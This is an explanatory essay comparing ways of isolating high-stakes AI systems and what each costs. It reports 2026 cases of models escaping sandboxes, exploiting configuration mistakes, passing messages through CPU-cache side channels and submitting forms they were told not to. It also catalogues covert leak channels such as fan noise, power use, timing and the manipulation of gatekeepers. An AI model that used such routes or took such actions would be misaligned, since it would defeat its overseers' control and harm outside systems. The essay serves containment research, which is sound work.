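# Air-gapped and sealed operation of high-stakes AI systems: what each closes off and what it costs

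## What it means to isolate an AI system

Isolating an AI system means controlling what it can reach and what can reach it. Computer security specialists have dealt with untrusted programs for half a century, and much of what they learned applies to AI, though some does not because a capable AI model can look for gaps in a barrier that an ordinary program would never find.

A laboratory with a model that may be dangerous, or whose abilities nobody has measured yet, has to decide whether the model may open web pages, install software, exchange notes with other copies of itself, or talk to the staff. After OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on any research job that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. A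 month later, a significant number were still waiting, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

An AI system is isolated when no unapproved channel crosses its boundary. A channel is any route by which information or influence can pass between the system and the outside world, and the boundary encloses everything the system may reach. Decisions about isolation matter most for high-stakes systems, which are those whose unauthorised action or theft could cause severe or irreversible harm.

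### What sits inside the boundary

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into pre-training on a large body of data, alignment (further training towards the behaviour its developers want) and inference (the ordinary running of the model). A training run is one stretch of adjusting the weights. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that comes up most often in discussions of isolation, the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, which can include getting round a restriction. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models,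 has been removing or fixing training environments that rewarded this behaviour.

An agent is a model connected to tools and left to take many steps towards a goal. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. OpenAI runs these actions in sandboxes, which its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The model's weights may therefore be on different machines from the ones where its actions run, and a boundary around only the sandbox doesn't determine who can access the weights.

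### Four modes

The loosest of the four modes is the filtered network, a connected system that blocks all traffic except to listed destinations. A school tablet that opens only the exam site is an example. In AI work, the listed destination is often a store of software packages, because agents that write code need to install them. OpenAI used to give sandboxed models access to such a store for this purpose. A filter depends on someone anticipating everything a permitted destination or tool makes possible, which is hard. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

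An offline environment replaces the live internet with stored web pages and simulated services inside the boundary. It works like a flight simulator, where the controls respond but no aircraft moves. The machines need not be physically disconnected, as long as the AI system reaches a copy instead of the live web when it tries to go online.

An air-gapped system has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. An old desktop that has never been online and gets its files from a memory stick is one example. People can still use the system in person and carry storage media in and out, so an operator can type questions to it and read the replies.

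A sealed system allows no input or output during a run, so it cannot receive prompts, converse with operators or return results. A rough everyday equivalent is a laptop started on a long calculation and then locked in a safe. The operator has to load everything beforehand and learns nothing until the system is unsealed. Unsealing means opening any channel, whether to read a result, load an update or move to a less strict mode. The modes can overlap, since an offline environment can run on an air-gapped machine or inside a sealed one.

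Few sources distinguish these terms. When OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it was training its most advanced models without the internet, the news digest seldon.report's *OpenAI now trains its frontier AI models with no internet access* (2026) described the change as OpenAI "air-gapping" its training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, wrote only that the models would no longer have internet access during training. Campbell's wording is better. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET, uses "air-gapping" to mean physically separating data centres from the internet, and distinguishes this from OpenAI's store of cached pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the barriers as sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters. Such perimeters can depend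 on settings that may be wrong, a risk that a machine with no outside connection doesn't have. OpenAI had already paused frontier training on 20 September because a model had used a configuration mistake to get out of the offline environment.

"Sealed," "boxed" and "isolated" are also used loosely. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore's reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, defines boxing as isolating a powerful AI except for limited communication with a human liaison. A system that communicates with a liaison may be air-gapped, but it isn't sealed. The difference matters because one of the two challenges on that page is whether the AI could persuade its keeper to let it out, and during a sealed run it has nobody to persuade. The labels "air-gapped" and "boxed" don't specify which channels are still open, so anyone who hears them needs to ask.

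### Three purposes

Laboratories isolate AI systems for three reasons. The one that has received the most attention lately is to stop the AI from acting on the outside world. The Tribune describes cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In one, a Claude model submitted an online form even though its instructions told it to stop before submitting. In another, a run sent a police tip form full of invented information, which the recipient's system flagged as spam and did not forward. Nobody had authorised either action, though Anthropic judged the harm minimal.

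Isolation can also keep outsiders away from the AI. An intruder may want to copy the weights or manipulate the model, for instance by planting text that it will take for instructions (prompt injection). Theft was the main worry when OpenAI described its research infrastructure in 2024. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) gives the primary objective as safeguarding weights and algorithms, and most of the measures it lists are checks on people and workloads, such as login controls, narrow permissions, and approval by several parties before anyone reaches a sensitive resource. These checks have some bearing on what a model can do from inside, but they are meant mainly to protect the model rather than to contain it.

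The remaining purpose is to keep information from the AI. A test is not valid if the model can look up the answers, and OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees is simple, such as finding answers on public websites. A laboratory may also want to hide how its monitoring works, or to keep agents on separate tasks from learning each other's findings.

A barrier that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. Suppose a laboratory continuously feeds a system fresh web pages through hardware that only lets data in. The AI cannot use that connection to act on websites, and a thief cannot use it to steal the weights. But the feed also brings in any published answers to the laboratory's tests and any text that outsiders have planted in the pages.

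In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had teams of its own agents red-team the new training environment, that is, try with permission to break its defences in order to find weaknesses. According to the company's statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from the company's monitoring. They did find side channels, which are unintended channels that arise from how hardware or software behaves, and agents could use these to communicate with each other. The environment therefore isolated the agents fairly well from the internet, but not fully from each other. This is OpenAI's own account, and its wording leaves open the possibility of internet routes that were harder to use or easier to detect. OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences.

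### Where the idea comes from

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) distinguishes between guarding a system and containing it. In its example, a customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from reading files it had no right to, but it could still harm the customer in two ways. It might do its job badly, in which case the wrong answers would at least be evidence. Or it might pass the customer's data to the program's owner, generally without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is to constrain a program while it runs so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

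Lampson listed possible leaks. Some are obvious, such as writing a file where the owner will find it, but a program can also encode information less obviously in the bill for its services or in its effect on how fast the computer runs for everyone else. He then stated a rule, which he called total isolation, that would stop all these leaks if the program also keeps no memory from one use to the next: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." A call here is any transfer of control that the program causes.

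He also thought the rule quite impractical. A program can hardly run without calling on the operating system, and some of those calls happen implicitly, such as when the system moves data between memory and disk. So he settled on a weaker rule, under which anything a confined program calls must be either confined itself or trusted not to leak. To prevent leaks through the bill and the load on the machine, he proposed that the caller fix in advance what outsiders would see, even if the operating system had to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity to match. Where that was too wasteful, the caller could accept some leakage and limit its rate.

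All of this works only if the trusted part has blocked every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His note argues that confinement is plausible but includes no proof or working system.

Total isolation is the closest precedent for the sealed mode, but it is less strict because Lampson's program still returned an answer to its caller. The danger was that the program could leak information to others. A powerful AI system's answer can also put the caller at risk, because it may contain manipulation or harmful code. Sealing therefore blocks the answer too until the run ends.

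Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, applied the question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They wanted a container in which researchers could get reliable results from testing a system they did not fully understand. Their example is an AI trained to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. It discovers that bugs in the game raise its score, then finds bugs in the software that runs the game, and ends up running its own code on a server, all to get more points. Researchers would learn about this behavior by testing the system, but the behavior would occur during the test, so the paper warns that tests of whether testing is safe may be unsafe themselves.

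For this aim, the container had to do more than cut the network. Babcock and colleagues also wanted it to protect the logs from the AI, support automatic shutdown checks that the AI could not remove, let researchers repeat a test exactly, return the hardware to a clean state afterwards and keep simultaneous tests apart. An air gap reduces the number of channels but leaves the test data and the hardware open to tampering. They also suggested that beyond some level of intelligence an untrusted system should have no two-way conversations with people, and that beyond a higher level even its log files would need careful handling. These restrictions come fairly close to sealing.

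In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) cite the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's view that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and agree that it is not a lasting solution. They see it as a tool for testing and developing systems with stronger safety properties, such as value learning, where the AI learns what people value and furthers it, and corrigibility, where it helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. A system with both properties would not need containment, but they think developers are very unlikely to achieve this on the first attempt, so containment is meant to limit the damage from failed attempts.

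Both papers are proposals, and neither tests a container. Their prediction that many kinds of AI would try to take control of their test environments came from reasoning about goals. The July 2026 incident gives that prediction some support, and the motive was closer to the Mario story than to a drive for survival, since OpenAI names cheating on assigned tasks as a primary cause. OpenAI's present policy resembles the 2017 view. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and relies more on alignment and other controls as the model gains wider access. It also says not to rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

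Isolating AI systems went from a theoretical question to a practical one in 2026, when models got past barriers their developers were relying on. By late October, Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, and Campbell was reporting that OpenAI had ended it for frontier training.

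## List the channels and see which ones each mode closes

Finding out what a mode does requires checking each channel to see whether anything still gets through, and in which direction. OpenAI's red team found that a barrier that isolates agents from the internet may not isolate them from each other.

### The channels

Even a network link meant only for reading carries information both ways. A computer has to send a request to get a web page, and the request can contain text the sender chose. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran an experiment in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out. His rules give the example of a gatekeeper who grants "input-only access" to an internet connection that can still send arbitrary page requests, which a real AI could obviously use to escape. An air gap removes the links, but staff can put one back. Babcock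 and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers might create unintended connections while working around a technical problem.

Internal services with their own outside links are easy to miss, because the AI system itself never connects to the internet. If an agent asks a package store inside the boundary for software it doesn't have, and the store fetches it from the internet, the agent's request goes out and a stranger's file comes in. A shared drive that synchronises with a cloud account works much the same way. Lampson's weaker rule would require the laboratory to confine such a service too, or to trust it not to leak.

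Removable media, such as memory sticks and disks, also carry data in both directions, and the person carrying them may not know everything on them. An air-gapped laboratory usually depends on them more than a connected one does, since it has no other way to bring in data or take out large results.

Operators are another channel. Every prompt reveals something to the AI system about the person typing. Chen and colleagues include this among their escape paths because conversation can reveal human weaknesses such as limited memory and changeable emotions. The system's replies can mislead operators, and if it is allowed to produce images, it could hide messages in them or exploit flaws in the software that displays them.

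Logs and metrics are output too, including easily overlooked ones such as a graph of electricity use. A system that can vary how much computation it does can change that graph, and Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an AI might use this to signal to researchers or distant third parties. They worried particularly about messages reaching non-experts, who may not realise that plugging something in could matter.

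Shared hardware is a channel because jobs on the same machine compete for memory and processor time, so each can detect traces of the other's activity. In a rented data centre, the other job may belong to a different customer.

Data kept between runs lets one run pass information to the next. Saved notes and caches are the obvious examples. Deleted files can also remain in a disk's free space, and changes to firmware, the low-level software stored in a device, can survive an ordinary wipe of the disk.

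Computers also give off radio waves, sound and heat. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy imagines an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Another example in the literature is a message encoded in the intervals between two beeps from a sound card. Technology for suppressing radio emissions exists, but Babcock and colleagues noted that it was mainly military and not in common use. Even recent proposals tend not to address these leaks. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which would keep many superintelligent systems in separate boxes, treats electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal leakage as out of scope. It also acknowledges that more boxes mean a higher chance of at least one escape. If ten boxes each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be almost 10%.

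The trained model is itself a channel, probably the one people think about least. Whatever the model learned in isolation goes with the weights to wherever they run next. The weights also carry information from the training data into an isolated environment. For a language model, that data includes a large share of what people have written, quite possibly including papers on how to contain AI.

No list of channels is complete. For example, it can't include the attacks using undiscovered physics that Chen and colleagues mention. Babcock and colleagues were more worried about ordinary software flaws, which seems the right priority.

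### The four modes compared

In the table, "closed" means nothing passes through the channel during a run if the barrier works as designed, "narrowed" means the mode removes part of the channel, and "open" means the mode does not restrict the channel.

| Channel | Filtered network | Offline environment | Air-gapped | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network links | Narrowed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
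| Internal services with outside links | Open | Narrowed | Closed | Closed |
| Removable media | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Operators' prompts and screens | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Logs and metrics | Open | Open | Narrowed | Closed |
| Shared hardware | Open | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Data kept between runs | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Physical emissions | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed |
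| The trained model itself | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. Network links in an offline environment are marked "closed", but that depends on software and settings, and OpenAI's configuration mistake in September 2026 showed how those can go wrong. Babcock and colleagues found in 2017 that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. An air gap narrows the logs and metrics channel only because staff have to read them on site instead of on a remote dashboard. It narrows the shared hardware channel because neighbouring jobs must be inside the gap too.

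In the last column, "sealed" means that a laboratory has locked the machine in a room with no network and no people. The machine still gives off sound and radiation, though fewer people and devices are nearby to pick them up. Unless someone has wiped it, it still holds data from earlier runs, and it may share a power supply or cooling system with machines outside the room. The model still brings in what it learned before, but its weights can't leave until the run ends. A strict seal, which would close every channel in the table, also requires shielding, dedicated hardware and a clean start.

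### What sealing adds to an air gap

The first three modes differ mainly in how they treat networks. All three let people talk to the AI system and carry files in and out, which only sealing prevents.

Sealing a run changes more than the shorter list of open channels suggests. In conversation, an AI can try one approach, see how the operator reacts and try another. In a sealed run, it gets no reaction and can leave only a single result, written without knowing who will read it or in what mood. A manipulative message might still work, but the AI cannot adjust it.

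The protection lasts only until someone reads the result. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a leakproof system, one from which no information escapes, "is impossible, or at least pointless." *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) reaches a similar view through a scenario in which a message from extraterrestrials contains an AI. A small government group runs the AI on an isolated computer, with bombs ready to destroy it. The paper assumes that the researchers will talk to the AI, since running it would otherwise bring no benefit. The AI then offers a cure for cancer and asks for something small in return, such as 10% more computing capacity.

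"No benefit" goes a bit too far if it means that only conversation is worth having, because a sealed run that returns one number at the end can also be useful. But somebody has to read that number, so a useful system can't stay sealed permanently.

*On Controllability of AI* reproduces a proof that no program can check in advance, in general, whether it is safe to run a system or open its result. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any computation, someone could write a program that performs it and then harms people if it finishes. The checker's answer for that program would show whether the computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every computation. The proof applies to arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular result of a simple kind, such as a list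 of eight yes/no answers.

Another way to keep the conversation is to lock the operator in as well. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) includes a design for a glass box with airtight doors through several surrounding layers. The operator sits inside with nothing but clothes and cannot reach the computer's hardware during an episode, a bounded period of interaction. The paper argues that the shielding has to block only a limited band of frequencies, because very low ones carry too little information in the time available and the operator lacks the energy to produce very high ones. For sound travelling along the supports, it suggests detecting each wave and producing another that cancels it further along. It also considers an operator who signals by blocking passing subatomic particles.

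This design allows dialogue because the operator is sealed inside the boundary with the AI. The paper puts the cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company, but it leaves signal cancelling as an engineering problem that it does not rigorously solve. The walls alone would not be enough, because the operator eventually leaves with any ideas the AI has given them. The design therefore also limits the AI's goals to rewards within the episode, so that it should have no reason to plant anything for later.

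### Does sealing protect the test itself?

Babcock and colleagues objected to air gaps for a different reason. They argued that disconnecting a machine does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems, or the hardware. The AI might modify the hardware so that something persists after the test. An AI that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to find. If it can alter the logs, researchers will see the altered version instead of a record of what it computed.

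Sealing keeps outside help from contaminating a test score, because the AI can't look up answers or receive hints from an operator during the run. But the AI can still tamper with the record, and nobody is watching it at any point in the run. A researcher who later finds a clean log learns little from it unless something the AI couldn't reach wrote it.

Sealing makes monitoring worse. People can watch an air-gapped system live and turn it off, but a sealed one has to rely on automatic shutdown checks inside the boundary. Babcock and colleagues call these checks tripwires and did not want the AI to be able to inspect them in detail.

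A tripwire also creates a small channel, because people outside can notice when the run stops. If the AI can set off the tripwire at any second of a day-long run, it has 86,400 moments to choose from, so the timing can carry about 16 bits. (A bit is the information in one yes/no choice.) Lampson's remedy for leaks through the bill works here too. The operators decide in advance when to open the machine and keep to that time even if the run stops early.

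Sealing doesn't protect the hardware during a run. Afterwards the laboratory can restore the machine to a known state or destroy it, but the same is true of an air-gapped machine, so the objection largely stands. Answering it requires a reliable reset and monitoring that the AI can't tamper with, and a laboratory needs both in either mode.

### Yampolskiy's levels of communication

"Open" in the air-gapped column could mean anything from free chat with the AI to only yes/no answers. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) proposes a protocol with a scale of communication levels. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each higher level restricts both input and output more tightly. Researchers begin at a high level. If they confirm that the system is safe there for a given time, they reset it to its initial state and move down one level. They repeat this until they reach the amount of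 communication they want. A sealed run would be at the top of this scale, while an air-gapped system could be almost anywhere below.

The reset stops the AI from using at one level what it learned about its keepers at the level above. It works only if it clears everything, including changes to data and firmware, which the table shows are the hardest channel to close. The keepers still remember what they have read, and may have come to trust the system.

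A harder problem is that good behaviour at one level may not predict good behaviour at the next. An AI that can say only yes or no has few ways to misbehave, so a month of good behaviour under that limit is weak evidence of how it would behave with a keyboard. An AI that wants more freedom also has a reason to behave well until it gets it. Yampolskiy doubts that long-term secure confinement is possible, but hopes his protocol will give researchers a little more time.

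He pairs the levels with what he calls safe questions, which have restricted answers that a person could have found without the AI. For example, engineers who intend to test all eight of their candidate designs might ask the AI which to test first. A good answer saves them time, and a bad one wastes only one test, because they wouldn't build a design just because the AI recommended it. The drawback is that the AI contributes nothing that people couldn't eventually have worked out.

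A stricter version limits output to a few yes/no questions and securely shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, so the AI can't encode a message in their order. Babcock and colleagues class this as heavy containment, meaning containment that people have strong theoretical reasons to trust even against a superintelligence. If the shuffle hides which answer belongs to which question, someone reading eight answers learns only how many were yes. There are nine possible counts, so the answers can carry just over three bits of information instead of eight.

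### Is it easier to block input than output?

Yampolskiy's scheme restricts information flow in both directions together. An AI safety researcher who posts as davidad argues in *Side-channels* that the two directions are very unequal. Security specialists often say that side channels are inevitable, and he agrees for information leaving a computer. Everything that happens in a machine tends to radiate information in all directions, so anyone outside can pick it up with a precise clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor. Distance is the best defence, but it is far from perfect.

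A deterministic program, which always produces the same result from the same inputs, has few ways to learn about the outside. If the computer runs it correctly, the result can't depend on which room the computer is in, who owns it or what the weather is like. The program can use only its inputs and whatever it can infer from them, though it may also be able to infer that somebody has enough computing power to run it.

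Davidad concludes that, under two conditions, a laboratory can prevent an AI built for a specific task from learning any particular facts about subjects such as human psychology or virology. First, the training inputs must be just as likely to occur in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds built the AI. Games of Go that the system plays against itself meet this condition. Second, the sandbox must be deterministic, with error-correcting memory and no clock, network functions or source of randomness. He adds that neither condition is met by default.

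Commenters on *Side-channels* raised several objections to the second condition. One pointed out that the way a computer rounds fractions reveals details of its design. Davidad replied that most of these conventions are natural ones that alien engineers might share, and that a laboratory could filter out the exceptions. Another commenter raised Spectre, a family of processor flaws that lets a sandboxed program infer private data from traces the processor leaves behind. Davidad answered that this requires a clock or something similar, which the sandbox wouldn't provide. The commenter still objected that any leftover unpredictability in the hardware might serve as a crude clock.

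Memory errors are another possible source, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit. Davidad cites a rate of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and puts the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at roughly one to three million device-hours. That implies 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults for the whole run, or 0.2 to 60 for a run a thousand times longer. Even the larger number would give the AI almost no information about virology, because the errors are close to random.

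On the narrow question, davidad seems to have the stronger argument, at least for a laboratory willing to do the engineering. Blockchain systems already run programs deterministically, because many computers have to agree on each result. Making training deterministic takes more work, since many chips run in parallel and the order in which they finish can affect the outcome. Davidad thinks a laboratory could do this without noticeably losing speed compared with current good practice.

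Most current systems don't meet his first condition, so the argument doesn't apply to them. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of psychology, virology and computer security, and filtering out everything that the text implies would be extremely hard. Without that condition, the guarantee covers only new information. A sealed run offers roughly the same protection, since no new information arrives but the system still has everything the operators loaded beforehand, including the weights.

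This asymmetry is a problem for anyone who isolates an AI to stop it acting on the world, because nobody can fully guarantee that its output is blocked. A physical leak does need a receiver, so an AI signalling with its fan achieves nothing if nobody is listening. It is harder to dismiss Davidad's other worry, that once people learn a computation's result, its influence can spread in ways that are hard to avoid or even notice.

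### What a limit on output can protect

Researchers can't block all output and still use the system, but they can try to limit the amount of output and calculate the most information it could carry. Eight yes/no answers can form 2⁸ = 256 different messages, so they carry at most 8 bits. Text is counted in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 2,000-token report carries at most about 33,000 bits, or roughly 4 kilobytes.

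Now suppose that the AI, or a thief working through it, wants to copy its weights out through this text. Take weights of one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. At one million tokens a day, the channel carries at most 16.6 million bits a day:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 16,600,000 ≈ 480,000 days ≈ 1,300 years

Getting the stolen data out would take about 240 million reports of 2,000 tokens each. That assumes every token is used entirely to carry stolen data, which would make the reports gibberish that any reader would notice. If the text had to make sense and each token hid one bit, getting the data out would take about 22,000 years.

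The protection weakens when the channel is wider or the thief needs less data. A thief who accepted a rougher copy at a quarter of the size would need about 330 years. A public service producing a billion tokens a day could in principle emit the full terabyte in 16 months, so the long estimates apply to a laboratory with one narrow channel, not to a commercial product. Small secrets get almost no protection. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 16 tokens, and if an encrypted copy of the weights is already outside the boundary, leaking its key is equivalent to leaking the full terabyte.

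The number of bits is a much poorer measure of danger when an AI communicates with people. Someone who asks an AI whether a model is safe to release can make a disastrous decision based on a one-bit answer. Yudkowsky designed his experiment around the claim that an intelligence far beyond human level could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal." He persuaded some gatekeepers to release him even though they stood to lose money by doing so, and Babcock and colleagues report that others have replicated this. Although these informal games between people are weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed, they suggest that a few pages of text can be enough to persuade a gatekeeper. The same amount of text could carry only a tiny fraction of a model's weights.

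*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an oracle, a boxed AI that only answers questions, can still affect the world through its answers even if the boxing is perfect. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle among the dangers, though it considers oracles strictly safer than general AIs. One design in the 2017 paper is a low-bandwidth oracle, which may only select from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe.

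In that design the small number of bits helps because a careful team can read all 256 possible messages in advance and remove any that look dangerous. Nobody can do that for reports of 2,000 tokens, because there are 10 to the power of 10,000 possible ones. Even a vetted answer can be false, and a false "yes" is dangerous when the question is whether a reactor design is sound. Limits on output therefore protect weights far better than they protect people, since a limit that would make stealing the weights take a thousand years still lets out a page of false claims on the first day.

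## Count what each mode costs

Isolation mostly closes channels that the laboratory uses. Engineers install software through them, and staff use them to watch runs and repair faults remotely. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues proposed sorting containment measures by how much they burden developers.

A light measure takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Among the lightest is putting the computer's off-button where people can reach it. A medium measure noticeably reduces the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop. A heavy measure, such as letting the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions, severely hinders its performance, development or usefulness. "Heavy" describes only the burden a measure imposes, and a heavy measure isn't necessarily a strong barrier. A laboratory that air-gaps its machines but lets everyone carry memory sticks in and out bears the burden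 of an air gap without getting much of the protection.

The table rates each cost on this scale for a laboratory developing a large model with tools. A rating of "Light" can also mean no cost.

| Cost | Filtered network | Offline environment | Air-gapped | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost abilities | Light | Medium | Medium | Heavy |
| Unrealistic training for web agents | Light | Medium | Medium | Medium |
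| Slower patches and updates | Light | Light | Medium | Heavy |
| Staff on site | Light | Light | Heavy | Medium |
| Loss of outside monitoring and support | Light | Light | Medium | Heavy |
| Delay | Light | Medium | Medium | Heavy |

These grades are judgements that depend on the user. Someone who runs a finished model on one computer to summarise private documents may lose almost nothing by air-gapping it. The grades for unrealistic training are based on the assumption that an air-gapped or sealed laboratory has an offline environment inside the boundary. Without one, its agents could not practise using the web at all. A sealed run needs fewer people on site than an air-gapped one because nobody operates it, though someone still has to load, guard and open it.

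### Lost abilities

An isolated model can use only what its operators loaded in advance. Without a package store like the one OpenAI used to provide, the operators have to predict which software packages the model will need. Packages usually depend on other packages, so one missing package can stop a job.

A model without live search also has no information about events after its training data and stored pages end. How much this matters depends on whether an organization is training the model or using it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, distinguishes its research settings from those in which customers use released models. A company can train a model offline and still give it live search on release, but a hospital that runs a finished model behind an air gap has no live search while using it. If a manufacturer recalled a drug last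 week, the hospital's model will lack that information until someone adds it to the system.

### OpenAI's offline environment

OpenAI calls its substitute for the internet an "offline world". Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) explains that the company saved and indexed many web pages for models to search. The content can come from real websites, but the connection is simulated. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) adds that the company also uses simulated web environments. OpenAI says it uses this setup for all reinforcement learning on its most advanced ("frontier") models. Researchers had already built similar environments, including WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing web agents.

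Agents in this environment can still use a browser, run code and operate a computer, so they can practise writing search queries, following links and using applications. Each task's permissions determine which tools, files and services an agent may use, and agents allowed to collaborate can share specified resources.

Campbell reports OpenAI's view that the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation," and "most" implies that some evaluations do need it. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company concedes connectivity is useful for teaching models to browse. Both can be true, but neither statement gives the size of the loss from disconnecting.

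One obvious loss is that a stored page doesn't react to the agent. An agent can practise filling in a form to book a flight, but no seat is taken and no confirmation arrives unless engineers have also simulated the booking service. Other people also don't change the page while the agent is reading it.

Gaps in the collection are another problem. Suppose the store holds 95% of the pages that agents look for, and a task requires ten particular pages. If the gaps are independent, the chance that the store has all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% coverage, it is about 90%. The real loss should be smaller because agents can often find the same fact elsewhere, but even small gaps can still make many long tasks impossible.

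Agents may also learn habits that work only on the copy. OpenAI builds models for products such as Dots, an agent that browses and uses apps on a person's behalf, and after release these models will use the live web. A model that can tell the copy from the live web might also behave differently in each, which would make good behaviour during training weaker evidence of good behaviour later. Refreshing the copy helps with stale pages, but each refresh adds new material that someone has to check.

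Building the environment takes a lot of work. InfoCom describes a September post in which an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Nearly every post the engineer wrote drew five to ten comments asking why OpenAI didn't simply disconnect its models, which the engineer took as a sign of how little the public understood about training. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the same engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem. Each new task may need another service copied or simulated inside the boundary, so the table grades the loss of abilities in an offline environment as medium even though agents keep most of their tools.

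The offline environment is not air-gapped. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI reduced the outside connections after the Hugging Face incident but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI's red-teaming agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. The company has since installed patches and tightened the network restrictions.

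Years before, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called "airgap" underspecified and argued that the term understates the compromises involved in isolating services that are connected by nature. The company preferred flexible network isolation that would let AI systems work offline. Its 2026 design follows that preference. The design is cheaper than an air gap largely because of the connections it kept, which the agents also used to get through.

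### Patches and updates

On a filtered network, security patches can arrive automatically from a listed destination. The machines that host an offline environment can often get them the same way, as long as the agents can't reach that route. Behind an air gap, someone has to download each patch elsewhere, check it, carry it in and install it. During a sealed run nobody can install anything, so a flaw that the software's maker announces on the second day of a 30-day run stays unpatched for the remaining 28 days.

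Administrators of ordinary isolated machines can sometimes accept slow patching because outsiders can't easily reach unpatched flaws. That reasoning is much weaker when the machine runs a capable AI, since the possible attacker is already inside. OpenAI's red-teaming agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. A sealed AI that used such a flaw would still have no network to escape to, but it might take over the rest of the machine and tamper with the record of the run.

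### Moving the staff to the machines

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known objection to air-gapping in remarks to Fortune. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* dates those remarks to October 2026. According to InfoCom, he argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean putting research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

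Researchers at AI laboratories sit in city offices and log in to machines that may be a thousand kilometres away. An air gap around the data centre cuts off that login, so they would have to work on site, and a company that trains models at several sites would need people at each of them. Some researchers would refuse to move, and a competitor could hire them.

A laboratory could avoid some of this by including an office inside the air gap, connected to the data centre by a dedicated line that touches no other network. Governments run classified networks across many sites in roughly this way. Researchers could then stay in their own city, but they would have to work in a guarded room on computers without internet access, and the laboratory would have to protect the line. With thousands of researchers this would still be expensive, though Adler's scenario of teams moving to Iowa is probably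 the upper end of the cost.

His doubt about acting alone is harder to answer. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of a disastrous escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company isolates its systems perfectly, the chance drops to about 7.8%. That company bears the whole burden of isolation for a benefit everyone shares, and most of the danger remains.

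However, some benefits go to the company that pays for the air gap. Its weights are harder to steal, which matters to the company whatever its competitors do. Its models are also less likely to break into somebody else's systems, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that such break-ins are expensive for the company responsible. Adler's argument is therefore stronger against a company air-gapping its models to make the world safe than against one doing so to protect the models themselves.

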